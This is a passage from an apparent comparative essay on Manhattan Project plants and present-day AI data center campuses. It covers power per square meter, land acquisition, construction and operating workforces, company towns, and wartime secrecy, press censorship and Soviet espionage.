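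For whole sites, the best comparison is with Paducah and Portsmouth, which were single plants without towns. They used 140 to 210 watts per square meter, compared with 260 to 340 at the two operating AI campuses. Paducah's 750-acre plant area alone used about three times as much power per square meter as Abilene. A gigawatt campus therefore uses roughly as much land per watt as large enrichment plants did 70 years ago.

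AI buildings are designed to use much more power per square meter of floor than K-25 was. Abilene's planned capacity is about 3,200 watts per square meter, 20 times K-25's expected load of about 160. Much of K-25's floor held pipes, tanks and control panels, whereas AI companies try to place their chips close together.

The results also depend on the location of the power station and on average power use. Paducah's figures leave out the coal plants that supplied it, which needed land for boilers, coal and ash. Colossus 2's main turbines are in a different state from its original building, while Abilene has its gas plant on site. If Abilene's power use averaged 60 to 80 percent of capacity, its 340 watts per square meter would fall to between 200 and 270.

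### Condemnation in Tennessee and Washington

The Army took most of the Clinton land by condemnation, a government's power to take private property in return for compensation. It could occupy the land before settling the price. On October 6, 1942, a federal court granted the Army possession starting the next day.

Planners had expected to evict 400 farm families, but more than 1,000 lived on the site. Some came home to find a notice nailed to the door or to a tree. Most had six weeks to leave, and some had two. The government had already evicted a few of them twice, for the Great Smoky Mountains National Park and for Norris Dam. The TVA had helped the people it displaced resettle, but the Army had no money for this. Wartime shortages of tires and trucks forced some families to leave possessions behind.

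More than 200 landowners met on November 23 and agreed to hire lawyers and appraisers. The Army tried having juries of five citizens review its offers. The juries proposed higher prices in all five cases they heard, but the owners rejected those too, and the Army stopped using juries. The Department of Agriculture reviewed the original appraisals, found them fair, and concluded that farmers had overestimated the size and productivity of their land. The government eventually paid around $2.6 million for the land, about $47 an acre.

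The dispute reached Congress in February 1943, when John Jennings, the local representative, called for an investigation. A House subcommittee held hearings in Clinton and Kingston that August. Its report in December recommended changes to how the Army acquired land, but neither Congress nor the War Department gave the owners more money.

In July 1943 a junior officer brought Tennessee's governor, Prentice Cooper, a proclamation making the site a military exclusion area. Cooper tore it up. He said that nobody had told him what the works were for, and that the Army had driven farmers off their land and closed roads and bridges without compensating the counties. The Army later offered federal money for roads, and Cooper toured the site in November. The Army also agreed to pay Knox County $25,000 a year for one bridge, after which a judge in Anderson County threatened to close another until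 his county received a similar deal.

At Hanford the Army displaced about 1,500 people from three small communities and nearby farms. It divided the land by hazard. It bought the central area and leased much of the surrounding safety zone, where occupants could stay but might have to leave at short notice. Workers moved 177 graves from the cemetery at White Bluffs.

Hanford's farmers had good reason to think the first offers were low. Many appraisers came from Seattle or Portland and did not know the local crops. They visited in winter, when fields looked idle and some owners were away working in shipyards or serving in the military. Groves at first let farmers stay to harvest what they had planted. The 1943 harvest was unusually good and wartime prices were high, which made the appraisals look even worse. In July the Army decided the remaining residents were a security risk and gave them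 two days to leave. Irrigation districts, which farmers already used to share water and debts, hired lawyers and organized the resistance. The Army had not finished buying the land when the Manhattan Project ended in December 1946.

### Buying land for AI campuses

An AI company has to find willing sellers because it cannot condemn land. Sellers may ask for more if they know the buyer is Google or Meta, and the owner of the last parcel the company needs can hold out for a very high price. Companies therefore often hide their identity while negotiating, by using a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name or by asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements.

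In 2018, before the current rush to build AI campuses, Google sought tax breaks for a data center in Midlothian, Texas, under the name Sharka LLC. Local officials who knew the company's identity had agreed not to reveal it. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, signed a similar agreement over Project Blue, a data center complex planned for 290 acres near Tucson. County supervisors approved the land sale and rezoning in June 2025, before residents learned that the intended user was Amazon. In August the Tucson city council voted unanimously against annexing the site.

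Meta's second land purchase at Hyperion stayed quiet even though no unfamiliar buyer's name appeared in the land records. According to Goldman, several people at companies working around the site said Meta had bought the 1,400 acres from a local family business in about the fall of 2025. The parish assessor still listed the old owner in early 2026, because a new deed can take time to appear. By then contractors were working on the land, with permits posted too far from the public road to read. Meta declined to comment. The larger acreage reported in July is consistent with the purchase.

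A developer can also plan a campus without involving its eventual user. Crusoe selected a site in southeast Wyoming, obtained approvals and planned the power supply before Google bought it. In West Texas, Crusoe filed plans for two data centers totaling 1.5 million square feet, but their tenant was still unconfirmed when Udinmwen (2026) wrote *West Texas is getting another huge data center campus*. People nearby could learn the buildings' size and cost before they knew which company would use them.

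A project that needs rezoning is hard to keep secret because local boards usually have to consider the change at a public meeting. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a campus of more than a gigawatt intended for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and within weeks the township agreed to a settlement that let the project go ahead. A small township may not be able to afford to defend such a refusal in court.

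Some opposition comes from industry. According to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026), QGC, a gas producer owned by Shell, asked a council in Queensland, Australia, to put a 1.4-gigawatt campus leased by Anthropic on hold until QGC's gas operations were protected. The project had received federal environmental clearance on November 24. In Texas, Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* mentions a new moratorium on data center approvals but predicts it will have little effect.

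People can also lose their homes without selling any land. In *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*, Stan (2026) reported evictions around Hyperion as well as bonuses for teachers. In *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, Hunt and McAfee (2026) found that data center construction had set off a housing crisis in Abilene.

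## The people who build and run the plants

The Manhattan Project's contractors employed 125,310 people in June 1944, when employment peaked, and about two-thirds of them were building plants. The Stargate campus at Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Running Y-12 took about 22,000 people, while SB Energy expects the 17 data center buildings planned for Piketon to provide about 2,500 permanent jobs in all.

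### How many people built the atomic plants

The Manhattan District's volume on personnel gives monthly counts of builders and of people who ran the plants or did research.

| Month | Builders | Operators and researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| December 1944 | 46,726 | 61,449 | 108,175 |
| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
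| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

These figures are for contractors' employees and exclude soldiers, more than 3,600 of whom the Army had picked for their scientific or technical skills by August 1945. Operators and researchers first outnumbered builders in November 1944.

Hanford's construction force peaked at about 44,000 in June 1944. This is often rounded to 45,000, but higher figures are common. Former workers and a tour manager interviewed for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hanford Construction Camp* give figures from 45,000 to 55,000, possibly because the camp also housed families. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* reports nearly 50,000 workers in the camp and dates the peak of construction to late 1944. That date must be wrong, because by December all the project's sites together had fewer than 47,000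 construction workers.

Published workforce figures for K-25 range from 12,000 to more than 25,000, and the higher figure counts builders. The construction force approached 25,000 in May 1945, according to the Historical Marker Project's *Construction Workers*, and Army records give 25,266. The peak came after the first sections of the plant were running, because work on the K-27 extension had started in April. The Department of Energy writes that K-25 "employed 12,000 workers" without specifying what they did. They were probably operators, since the plant had twice that many builders.

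Y-12 had almost 12,000 construction workers at its peak in July 1944, according to the Department of Energy. The whole Oak Ridge reservation had about 47,000 in April 1944, when crews were also building K-25 and the town. The plants peaked in different months, so the sum of their peaks is not the reservation's total for any one month.

### Recruiting and turnover

Many more people passed through the project than worked there at any one time. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, read a total of about 610,000 hires, nearly five for every job at the peak, from an Army graph that runs through December 1946. He estimates that contractors made about 485,000 of these hires by August 1945, or one for every 250 Americans. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every site had to replace 17 percent of its workforce each month. Both totals count hires, so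 a worker who quit and came back could appear twice, and the number of different people was probably lower.

At Hanford, an average of 20 percent of construction workers left each month between April and June 1944. With a workforce of 44,000, the site would have had to hire 8,800 people a month to stay the same size. At Oak Ridge, the monthly rate was 17 percent.

Three Hanford builders resigned for every one the contractor dismissed. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, at 26 percent, and the Army blamed a quarter of those illnesses on dust. Only 2 percent of those who resigned complained about wages. Absenteeism accounted for about three-quarters of dismissals.

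Shorter hours made turnover worse. In August 1943 DuPont cut Hanford's construction week from 58 hours to 48, against General Groves's advice. Workers lost overtime pay, and skilled workers such as steamfitters and electricians began leaving at a much higher rate. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week of nine-hour days. Turnover fell, and recruiting improved.

From August 1943, the Army also had interviewers urge workers who were about to quit to return to their jobs or take another on the same site. An employer could refuse a certificate of availability to anyone who quit while still needed, which officially kept that person out of other work for 60 days. Strikes were a minor problem by comparison. From the start of construction through 1946, the project lost 0.1 percent of its potential construction time to labor disputes.

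Because of secrecy, recruiters could not use their best argument, that the work might help end the war. When Groves addressed Y-12's builders, he told them nothing about what they were working on or what he hoped it would achieve, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *More production buildings and expanded operations*.

The Army therefore relied on its legal priority over other employers. In mid-1943 Oak Ridge urgently needed about 300 laborers, so the War Manpower Commission, the federal agency that controlled wartime hiring, arranged for job applicants in six southern states to see the project's recruiters before any other employer could make them an offer. By June 1944 the project had first priority nationwide. Traveling recruiters did most of the hiring. In the month to December 20, 1943, government employment offices made only 12 percent of Hanford's hires.

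Hanford's recruiters interviewed more than 225,000 people, over four for each job. Stone & Webster, which built Y-12, interviewed about 400,000 for its whole program. Even so, Gosling writes, Y-12 was always short of workers skilled enough to meet its exacting specifications.

Electricians were especially scarce. In mid-1944 Hanford and Oak Ridge needed 2,500 more than ordinary recruiting could find. The under secretary of war, the president of the electricians' union, and Groves arranged to borrow electricians from other employers for 90 days at a time. The plan supplied enough of them, and the Army kept using it to find replacements for Oak Ridge.

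### The Hanford camp and Happy Valley

Hanford's builders lived in a camp about two miles by three on the site of the old town. Larry Denton, a clerk there, recalled that it held 40,000 people in barracks and another 10,000 in a trailer camp. Steam from parked locomotives heated the barracks. The camp had eight mess halls, where servers replaced bowls of food as fast as the diners emptied them.

Wages were the main attraction. Denton remembered earning a dollar an hour for ten hours a day, six days a week. Many recruits came from the South, because the War Manpower Commission kept the project from hiring workers away from shipyards and aircraft factories on the coast. Steve Buckingham, another Hanford veteran, said recruiting posters promised snow-capped peaks and sparkling rivers. The trains arrived at about two in the morning, and he joked that nobody would have got off in daylight.

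Women made up about 10 percent of the people hired, mostly for clerical, food service or domestic work. Black men made up about 14 percent, and contractors hired them mostly for low-skill construction jobs. The camp's barracks were segregated by race and sex, and the women's had a barbed-wire fence around them. Managers tried to keep people from leaving out of boredom. Workers built a 5,000-seat auditorium in seven days, and well-known dance bands played there. State law required customers at the camp's tavern to sit while drinking, so some workers hurried there after their shifts, claimed chairs and auctioned them off.

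K-25's builders had their own camp, Happy Valley, because the roads were poor and there were few places to live nearby. At its peak it housed 15,000 people in dormitories, barracks, trailers, houses and small huts called hutments, according to the Department of Energy's *Built in Secret, K-25 Site Would Serve Country for Decades* (2020). The camp had a school, shops, a post office and a bowling alley. Y-12's entire construction force and some of their families would have roughly filled it.

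Building quickly in remote places required these camps. Hanford needed a camp the size of a city for only about two years. Construction there started in March 1943, and the Manhattan District gives March 31, 1945, as the official completion date.

### Building an AI campus

Epoch AI reports 3,000 workers at Abilene in July 2025, and by September more than 6,000 people were working there. New Carlisle had around 4,000 builders in mid-2025. Louisiana officials expected Hyperion's construction workforce to peak at 5,000 when they announced the project in December 2024. Meta has since planned two and a half times as much floor space, so the project may need more workers at once, or the same number for longer.

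Construction at Piketon has barely started. Shillcock (2026), in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site in Pike County*, describes a six-year project. Pike County's term sheet includes a promise of "substantial construction employment" but no number. The number of workers will depend largely on how many of the 17 buildings SB Energy builds at once.

AI campuses also take far fewer hours of work to build. Builders at Oak Ridge had put in 218 million hours by August 1945. If Abilene averaged 4,000 workers on 50-hour weeks for two years, it would take about 21 million hours, or about a tenth of Oak Ridge's total. Oak Ridge's total is higher partly because it includes building a town, roads and railroad lines. The rest of the difference comes from the design of the buildings, the equipment inside them and the machines used to put them up.

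Abilene's eight buildings are similar, so crews can repeat the same work from one to the next. The Manhattan Project's contractors often had to build before engineers had finished the design. At Y-12, the first magnet coils failed because of contaminated oil, and Stone & Webster sent them back to the manufacturer for rewinding. It also kept altering the chemistry buildings as operators changed their procedures.

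K-25 required unusually careful work by hand, because even a small leak could let moist air into the uranium hexafluoride. Workers in lint-free gloves installed about 100 miles of gas pipe in sealed, filtered areas, and 400 to 600 people spent eight months testing the equipment. An AI campus also has a lot of piping, but most of it carries water or coolant at modest pressure, and a small leak is much easier to repair.

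Prefabrication moves work from the site to a factory. A supplier can assemble switchgear, batteries and controls into a complete electrical room, test it and deliver it by truck. Site crews then set it on a foundation and connect the cables. Computer racks arrive with their chips, wiring and cooling plates installed. Factory crews work indoors with fixed tools and can build a unit while site crews are still pouring its foundation, so prefabrication shortens the schedule and reduces the number of people on site. K-25 also used factory-built equipment, but workers still had to join thousands of separate pieces into one gastight system.

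Construction machinery has also improved. A modern excavator or satellite-guided grader lets one driver do work that once took several people, and mobile cranes can lift whole wall panels and equipment modules. These machines help most with earthmoving and structural work, and less with electrical work, because electricians still have to pull, connect and test cables in crowded rooms.

Electricians are a bottleneck now, as they were in 1944. The United States has roughly 800,000 of them, or one for every 420 people. At that rate a city of 130,000, such as Abilene, would have about 310. If a third of a 6,000-person crew were electricians, the campus would need 2,000, over six times that number. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, so during a two-year project higher wages mainly attract electricians from other places and jobs rather than producing many new ones. The War Department arranged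 for electricians to go to Hanford, but no federal agency can assign them to Abilene.

Most of these traveling workers have to find their own housing, so they compete with local residents for rental houses, hotel rooms and spaces for recreational vehicles. This explains how a campus with no company town could still cause the housing crisis that Hunt and McAfee described in Abilene. A camp would ease rents somewhat, but a developer has less reason to build one near an established city than the Army had in the desert.

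Some projects can be finished quickly without a wartime-sized crew. xAI reportedly built its first Memphis campus in 122 days, after being told it would take two years. The company started with an existing factory building, so it could skip much of the construction that occupied crews at K-25 or Abilene.

### Why Y-12 needed so many operators

Y-12 employed almost 22,000 people in August 1945. Its alpha racetracks contained 864 calutron tanks, and the smaller beta racetracks, which did the final enrichment, had 288. The plant had about 19 employees for every tank. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock took 3.5 people working 48 hours each. At any time, Y-12 had an average of five or six workers on duty per tank.

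Some of them sat at control panels and kept the ion beams on target. The beams wandered as temperatures, voltages and gas pressures changed, and an operator had to watch the meters and turn knobs to bring them back, a job no computer could do in 1945. Only scientists had run the laboratory machine at Berkeley, according to the National Park Service, but the Army could never have found enough of them to run more than a thousand tanks at the plant.

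Tennessee Eastman, the company that ran Y-12, instead trained local people, many of them young women just out of high school. They learned which readings to maintain but not what the machine did. Colonel Nichols later wrote that they produced more than Lawrence's scientists in a contest. The scientists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations, while the operators just corrected them.

The panel operators were only part of the workforce. A calutron processed uranium in batches. Workers loaded a charge, pumped the air out of the tank and ran it until the charge was used up. They then opened the tank, removed the collectors and cleaned the equipment. Most of the uranium missed the collectors and coated the inside of the tank. It was too valuable to throw away, especially in the beta tanks, so workers washed it off and chemists purified it for another run. Doubling the number of tanks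 roughly doubled this work, because workers had to open and clean each one separately.

Turnover at Y-12 was lower than in construction but still high. In early 1945 an average of 6.6 percent of its operating staff left each month, a rate that would mean about 1,450 departures a month at the August staffing peak. Half of the women who resigned did so to move elsewhere, including to go home or join a husband, compared with 17 percent of the men. About one dismissal in seven was for a security violation.

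K-25 needed fewer people because its gas flowed continuously through sealed equipment. Operators watched instruments and adjusted valves, and they could isolate a small group of stages for repair while the rest kept running. If the 12,000 workers reported by the Department of Energy were operating staff, the plant had about four for each of its 2,892 stages, compared with 19 for each calutron. Many of them must have been maintaining pumps and looking for leaks. Needing fewer workers was another advantage of gaseous diffusion when the government chose it for its postwar plants.

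Hanford's operating staff was even smaller. Richland's 12,000 residents included family members, so probably 5,000 or 6,000 workers lived there. A few people in a control room could run a reactor, because the chain reaction needed little adjustment once it was steady. Other workers ran the water plants, sealed the uranium fuel in cans and operated the chemical plants by remote control from behind thick concrete walls.

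### Promised and actual jobs at AI campuses

The 2,500 permanent jobs at Piketon are an estimate for the finished campus, and most of them depend on buildings that have no financing yet. There would be about 147 jobs per building, and they would pay an average of about $110,000 a year, or $275 million in total. The county's main tax-replacement payments depend on how many buildings operate, so the schools would receive the same amount if each building employed only 100 people.

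Companies have promised fewer jobs at other campuses. Louisiana originally announced that Hyperion would have at least 500 permanent jobs, and Amazon promised Indiana at least 1,000 when it announced its New Carlisle project in 2024. The companies made both forecasts before construction had gone far.

A campus's headcount depends on which companies' employees it includes. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle runs the computers for OpenAI, and other firms can supply guards, cleaners and repair crews. Counting only Oracle's employees would leave out many people who work there every day, while counting everyone with a badge could include technicians who visit only occasionally.

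In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's auditors found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employed about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors. At that rate, Abilene's planned 4 million square feet would need about 800 people. Hyperion's original plan had the same floor area, so its 500 promised jobs are plausible if they exclude most contractors. AI buildings could need more people than this estimate because they have more equipment and more cooling pipes per square foot than Virginia's ordinary data centers.

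Even a very large campus needs few on-site workers because software does most of the routine work. It monitors temperatures, assigns jobs to chips and moves work away from a server that fails. The workers mainly replace broken parts, maintain the power and cooling equipment, and guard the site. The engineers who train AI models can control the computers from another city.

A large AI campus still needs many repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by hardware. At the same rate, a campus with 450,000 chips would have about 210 a day. If each took two hours of a technician's time, 53 people working eight-hour shifts could handle a day's repairs. Many interruptions need no visit to the machine, but routine upgrades and faults that do not stop a training run add work. A staff in the hundreds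 is therefore reasonable, and one the size of Y-12's would be far larger than the work requires.

### Workers per megawatt

The table divides each workforce by the power figure used elsewhere in this comparison, which is the Army's expected load for the wartime plants and planned facility capacity for the AI campuses. For Piketon, it uses SB Energy's planned 10 gigawatts of generation instead of facility capacity.

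| Site | Power (MW) | Peak builders per MW | Operators per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | 200 | 60 | 110 |
| K-25 | 80 | 310 | 150, if the 12,000 were operators |
| Abilene | 1,200 | 5 | 0.7, estimated from Virginia's average |
| Piketon, as planned | 10,000 | Not announced | 0.25, promised |

Y-12 had about 160 times as many operators per megawatt as Abilene is likely to have. Its staff was 22,000, compared with about 800 for Abilene, and Abilene has six times the power capacity. Y-12 had 11 employees for every 100 kilowatts of planned load, which is as much power as a single unattended rack can use at Abilene.

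K-25's construction ratio is high partly because of how it is measured. Its builders also put up a 238-megawatt power station, and dividing by the station's capacity instead of K-25's expected load would lower the ratio from 310 to about 105. Abilene's ratio would be 2.5 using the workforce from July 2025 instead of September.

The ratio of builders to megawatts is not very informative for Hanford. The site had 44,000 builders and 85 megawatts of connected load in the reactor areas, or 520 builders per megawatt, but most of that electricity ran water pumps. Many of the builders worked on chemical plants, fuel shops and housing, which the pumping load doesn't reflect. If DuPont had cooled the reactors with water flowing downhill from a high reservoir, the site would have needed almost as many builders but much less electricity, and the ratio would have been much higher. Using the reactors'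 750 megawatts of heat instead gives 59 builders per megawatt. This nearly matches Y-12's ratio, but only by coincidence, because Hanford's heat was a byproduct of making plutonium, while Y-12's electricity was an input.

### Oak Ridge and Richland

Large operating staffs were the main reason the Army had to build towns. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Oak Ridge, TN* says engineers had to provide quickly for 30,000 workers. The town's population eventually passed 70,000. Many employees had families, and the town also needed people to staff its stores, schools, hospitals and buses. Commuting was hard because the government rationed gasoline and tires. A town inside the fence also let the Army control who came and went.

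At Hanford the Army housed the temporary builders in a camp and the permanent operators and their families in Richland, about 25 miles away. Gustav Albin Pehrson, an architect from Spokane, planned Richland and designed houses that residents called Alphabet Houses because each floor plan had a letter. DuPont and the Army added prefabricated houses to fill the town faster. Black workers had to live on the east side of Pasco, where much of the housing was substandard and basic city services were missing.

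The Army acted as landlord and local government in these towns, which helped it retain workers but gave it many problems unrelated to uranium. Exit interviews showed that workers missed the ordinary attractions of a city, so the Army built movie theaters, tennis courts and bowling alleys. It also set up nurseries for working mothers and persuaded nearby stores to stay open at night so that employees would not miss work to go shopping.

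A campus with 800 employees can usually rely on nearby towns, because workers can drive to it and the company does not need to keep their homes secret. Abilene's likely staff would be about 0.6 percent of the city's population. Piketon is harder because Pike County has only about 27,000 residents. If all 2,500 promised employees moved there and their households averaged two and a half people, the county would gain about 6,250 residents, more than a fifth of its current population. But some employees will already live in the county or commute from elsewhere, and the jobs would arrive gradually as the buildings open. The county may still need more housing and larger schools, but ordinary builders and local governments can provide them.

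### Work done away from the site

The Manhattan Project's headcounts left out some of the people who made its equipment. The monthly totals include research laboratories and the main suppliers that the Army paid on a cost-plus basis, but not everyone at companies that filled ordinary orders. Kellex, the New York company that designed K-25, grew to more than 3,700 employees. Chrysler devoted a whole Detroit factory to making K-25's diffusers, the nickel-plated tanks that held the barriers. It employed several thousand people there and delivered more than 3,500 diffusers. Adding just these two workforces to the builders at the site would raise K-25's peak workforce by at least a fifth.

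Wellerstein's graph shows only a couple of thousand workers at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, far fewer than at Oak Ridge. AI companies have a similar division between the people who design models and those who run the buildings. The designers may never visit the campus.

For an AI campus, the work done elsewhere is probably a much larger share of the total, because computing equipment costs more than anything else on the site. NVIDIA designs its chips but pays other companies to make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which has more than 80,000 employees. Only a small fraction of their work could reasonably be assigned to Abilene, because they also make chips for phones and for many other customers. Other factories make memory, assemble servers and build transformers, chillers and gas turbines. Prefabrication adds to the off-site work, so the developer can save less labor than a fall in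 the number of builders at the campus suggests.

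## What outsiders noticed at the atomic plants

People who lived near Oak Ridge and Hanford could see that the Army was building something enormous. The Army only partly hid the size of the sites, and most residents did not learn what the plants were for until August 6, 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

| Outsiders | Knew of a large plant? | Knew how large? | Knew what it made? |
|---|---|---|---|
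| Neighbors and most workers | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Utility engineers | Yes | Yes, in megawatts | No |
| Editors and members of Congress | Many did | Some did | A few knew or guessed |
| Germany and Japan | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Soviet Union | Yes, from spies | In part | Yes |

### The "mystery load" at Hanford

In January 1943 the Defense Plants Corporation, a federal agency that paid for war factories, asked the Bonneville Power Administration to supply electricity to a new customer at Hanford. The corporation was already setting up metal and chemical plants in the region to use power from the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning agency. The request was strange only because nobody at Bonneville knew what the new customer would do with the power.

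Two Bonneville engineers, Hoard and Curtin (1946), recalled in *Power system development for service to Hanford plutonium plant* that they were not to discuss the plant's location, its power demand or the routes of its lines unless they absolutely had to. Even the fact that the supply had to be exceptionally reliable was secret. Because of the secrecy, they at times despaired of learning enough about Hanford's equipment to design the system properly.

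Bonneville knew the size of the load because a utility needs that figure to plan its supply, but it could infer little from it about the plant's purpose. Hanford's reactor areas had a connected load of 85 megawatts, as much as an aluminum smelter making about 37,000 metric tons a year would have used, and the Northwest already had smelters. A physicist who heard that a plant beside a cold river needed unusually reliable power might have thought of a nuclear reactor, but a power engineer in 1943 had almost certainly never seen one.

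Homer Angell, a congressman from Oregon, nearly gave the secret away in April 1944. While defending the project's appropriations, he publicly mentioned the mystery load at Hanford and said the electricity was for "a new weapon of warfare". He said new manufacturing processes would turn large amounts of it into "the most important projectile yet developed". The federal Office of Censorship tried to keep the *Oregon Journal*, a Portland newspaper, from reporting his remarks, but the paper published them.

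The council concludes that the secret survived, and Angell's mistake about the process may have helped. Hanford used most of its power to pump water and did not turn electricity into a projectile. Angell did not mention uranium or atoms in the remarks the council quotes. Even so, he had connected a named place, a very large power demand and a new weapon, which was more than the Army wanted any foreign analyst to read.

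General Groves later complained of a similar incident. In a passage of his memoir reproduced in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, he recalled that a newspaper had reprinted a congressman's comment on Hanford from the *Congressional Record*. He suspected the paper did it to show him his security was weaker than he thought. He may have meant Angell, but he dated the incident to "not too long before the bombing", and Angell spoke 16 months before it.

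### What the censors tried to hide

By March 1943 newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford were reporting construction contracts, and the Army asked the Office of Censorship for a complete blackout. Nathaniel Howard, who ran the office's press division, replied that this was impossible. Sweeney explains in *Secrets of Victory* that much of the news came from public records and that nobody could hide thousands of workers on sites that big. Howard also feared that attempting a blackout would make reporters curious.

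So the censors concentrated on the plants' purpose. Howard first proposed a confidential note to editors in Tennessee and Washington, but Groves thought his draft revealed too much. On June 28, 1943, the office finally sent a note to newspapers and radio stations nationwide, naming neither state. It asked them not to mention war experiments involving atomic energy, or any of a list of elements. General George Strong, the head of Army intelligence, had suggested hiding uranium among harmless elements, so the list also included ytterbium and hafnium.

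The code was voluntary, and the office had few ways to punish a newspaper except by exposing it to public scorn and its competitors' anger. Sweeney nevertheless writes that no print journalist deliberately broke the code after reading and understanding it. The code let newspapers print restricted news that an appropriate authority had released, so the *Oregon Journal*, an apparent exception, could have argued that a congressman speaking in public was such an authority.

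Colonel Franklin Matthias, the Army officer in charge of Hanford, promised newspapers that if they kept quiet, he would make sure they got the story when it broke. He said he kept that promise on the day of the first bombing, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

### Leaks about workers, materials and places

Hiring caused one of the more serious leaks. General Tom Frazier, who ran the military draft in Tennessee, issued a statement one December about a new appeal board for the eastern part of the state. He mentioned that the board's area included the Clinton Engineer Works, which was in "secret war production" of a weapon that might end the war. The Associated Press sent out the story. The censors learned of it 59 minutes later, when a Knoxville newspaper called to ask for permission to print it. Some papers had already started their presses, and most of those removed the item at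 considerable cost.

Controls on materials caused another leak. The War Production Board restricted sales of uranium. The *Minneapolis Morning Tribune* reported this in a column, along with a remark that known explosives were "popgun affairs" compared with atomic energy. The column could be useful to an enemy without naming a plant, because a government that controls the sale of an obscure metal in wartime probably has a use for it.

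In August 1944 the radio commentator Arthur Hale told about two million listeners that the Army would split the atom and soon have a weapon, and he mentioned Pasco, a town near Hanford. The company that prepared his script had not checked it against the censorship code, and Hale did not know the rules. Military officials wanted to put censors in every radio station in the country. The Office of Censorship talked them out of it and asked for all recordings of the program to be destroyed.

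Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, calls a March 1944 story by Jack Raper of the *Cleveland Press* the worst violation of the press code. Raper, who had been on vacation in New Mexico, described Los Alamos as a "forbidden city" and named Robert Oppenheimer as its director. Los Alamos had a tiny fraction of Oak Ridge's workforce, but its small size did not keep a reporter from finding it.

An observer could have estimated K-25's size by counting the railroad cars that brought its coal. At the 80 megawatts the Army expected the plant to need, its power station would have burned about 960 tons of coal a day, or 19 cars of 50 tons each. The count would not have shown what the electricity was for. Watching for shipments of the finished product would not have helped either, because Y-12's uranium output was so small that couriers could carry it by hand.

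Groves's office counted 77 published references to the project and related subjects after the June 1943 note and sent the list to Jack Lockhart, Howard's successor. Lockhart answered that journalists had passed up thousands of other opportunities. He had a point, but one accurate reference in the wrong hands could have mattered more than all the stories newspapers did not print.

### Why the plants' purpose stayed secret from most people

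Groves's main rule was that people, such as Y-12's panel operators, should know only what their own jobs required. Until August 6, 1945, most Hanford employees knew only that the work was immensely important to the war, according to the Oregon History Project. That afternoon the Richland newspaper put out a one-page extra with the headline "It's Atomic Bombs".

This arrangement limited the damage that loose talk could do. A pipefitter from K-25 could describe an enormous building full of pipes, but he usually didn't know why the Army wanted it. The Atomic Heritage Foundation reports more than 1,500 investigations of leaks and careless conversations after September 1943, and disciplinary action for more than 1,200 violations of the rules on classified material. Most of the leaks were accidental.

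Germany and Japan also could not photograph the plants from the air, because neither had an airplane that could reach Tennessee or Washington State from its bases and return. The Army could ask editors not to print the word "uranium", but it could not have hidden K-25's half-mile-long building, with its 40 acres of roof, or the large power station near it from aerial photographs.

In the last year of the war, Japan released thousands of balloons carrying bombs, which drifted across the Pacific. One fell across the main transmission line to Hanford and shorted it, shutting down the cooling plant, according to Inside Science. Sweeney writes that the plant lost electricity for part of a day. DuPont had installed steam-driven backup pumps for this kind of failure. The balloon hit the line by pure chance, and Japan did not learn of it because the balloons carried no observers and the American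 press was not reporting where they landed.

### Spies and the missing physics papers

Physical secrecy was much less useful against the Soviet Union, which got its information from people who worked on the project. In *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, Klehr and Haynes describe Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist who passed secrets to Arthur Adams, a Soviet intelligence officer living illegally in the United States. The FBI and Army intelligence identified Hiskey as a spy and watched Adams, but Hiskey escaped punishment.

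The physicist Klaus Fuchs could tell Soviet intelligence about the gaseous diffusion process used at K-25 without visiting Tennessee, because he had worked on its theory with a British team in New York before he went to Los Alamos. George Koval, an American-born Soviet agent, had access to the site itself. The US Army sent him to Oak Ridge in 1944 as a radiation monitoring technician, and the job took him to different parts of the site. His spying did not become widely known until the Russian government honored him in 2007.

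A photograph of K-25 would have been a poor substitute for these sources. The hard part of gaseous diffusion was making a barrier with millions of tiny holes that uranium hexafluoride would not corrode or clog, and a photograph of the building would not have shown how to do that. The plants' size probably did help the spies indirectly, because contractors had to hire hundreds of thousands of people quickly and security officers could not investigate all of them thoroughly.

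Aftergood (2014) notes that the Army's internal history mistakenly claimed that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information.

Secrecy was also a clue. American physicists stopped publishing militarily useful work on fission early in the war. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had disappeared from the journals, and he wrote to Stalin that their absence pointed to a secret American program. He inferred the program's purpose before K-25 or Hanford was built.

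### How the Soviet Union hid its own plants

After the war, the United States wanted to know how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making, but it had great difficulty getting agents into Soviet plants.

Soviet planners took physical signs seriously from the start. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, warned that the cooling towers planned for the first plutonium plant would give off clouds of steam, especially in winter. He proposed moving the plant to a lake, which could absorb the heat without towers. Someone had objected that the lake would be a landmark for enemy aircraft, but Kurchatov answered that the area had many lakes of similar shape, and he got his way. Bukharin recounts the episode in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*.

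The Soviet government put its most important nuclear plants in ten closed cities that did not appear on maps. It banned flights over critical facilities and censored residents' mail. It used prisoners for much of the construction, then sent them to finish their sentences at remote camps in the far north to keep them from talking about the work.

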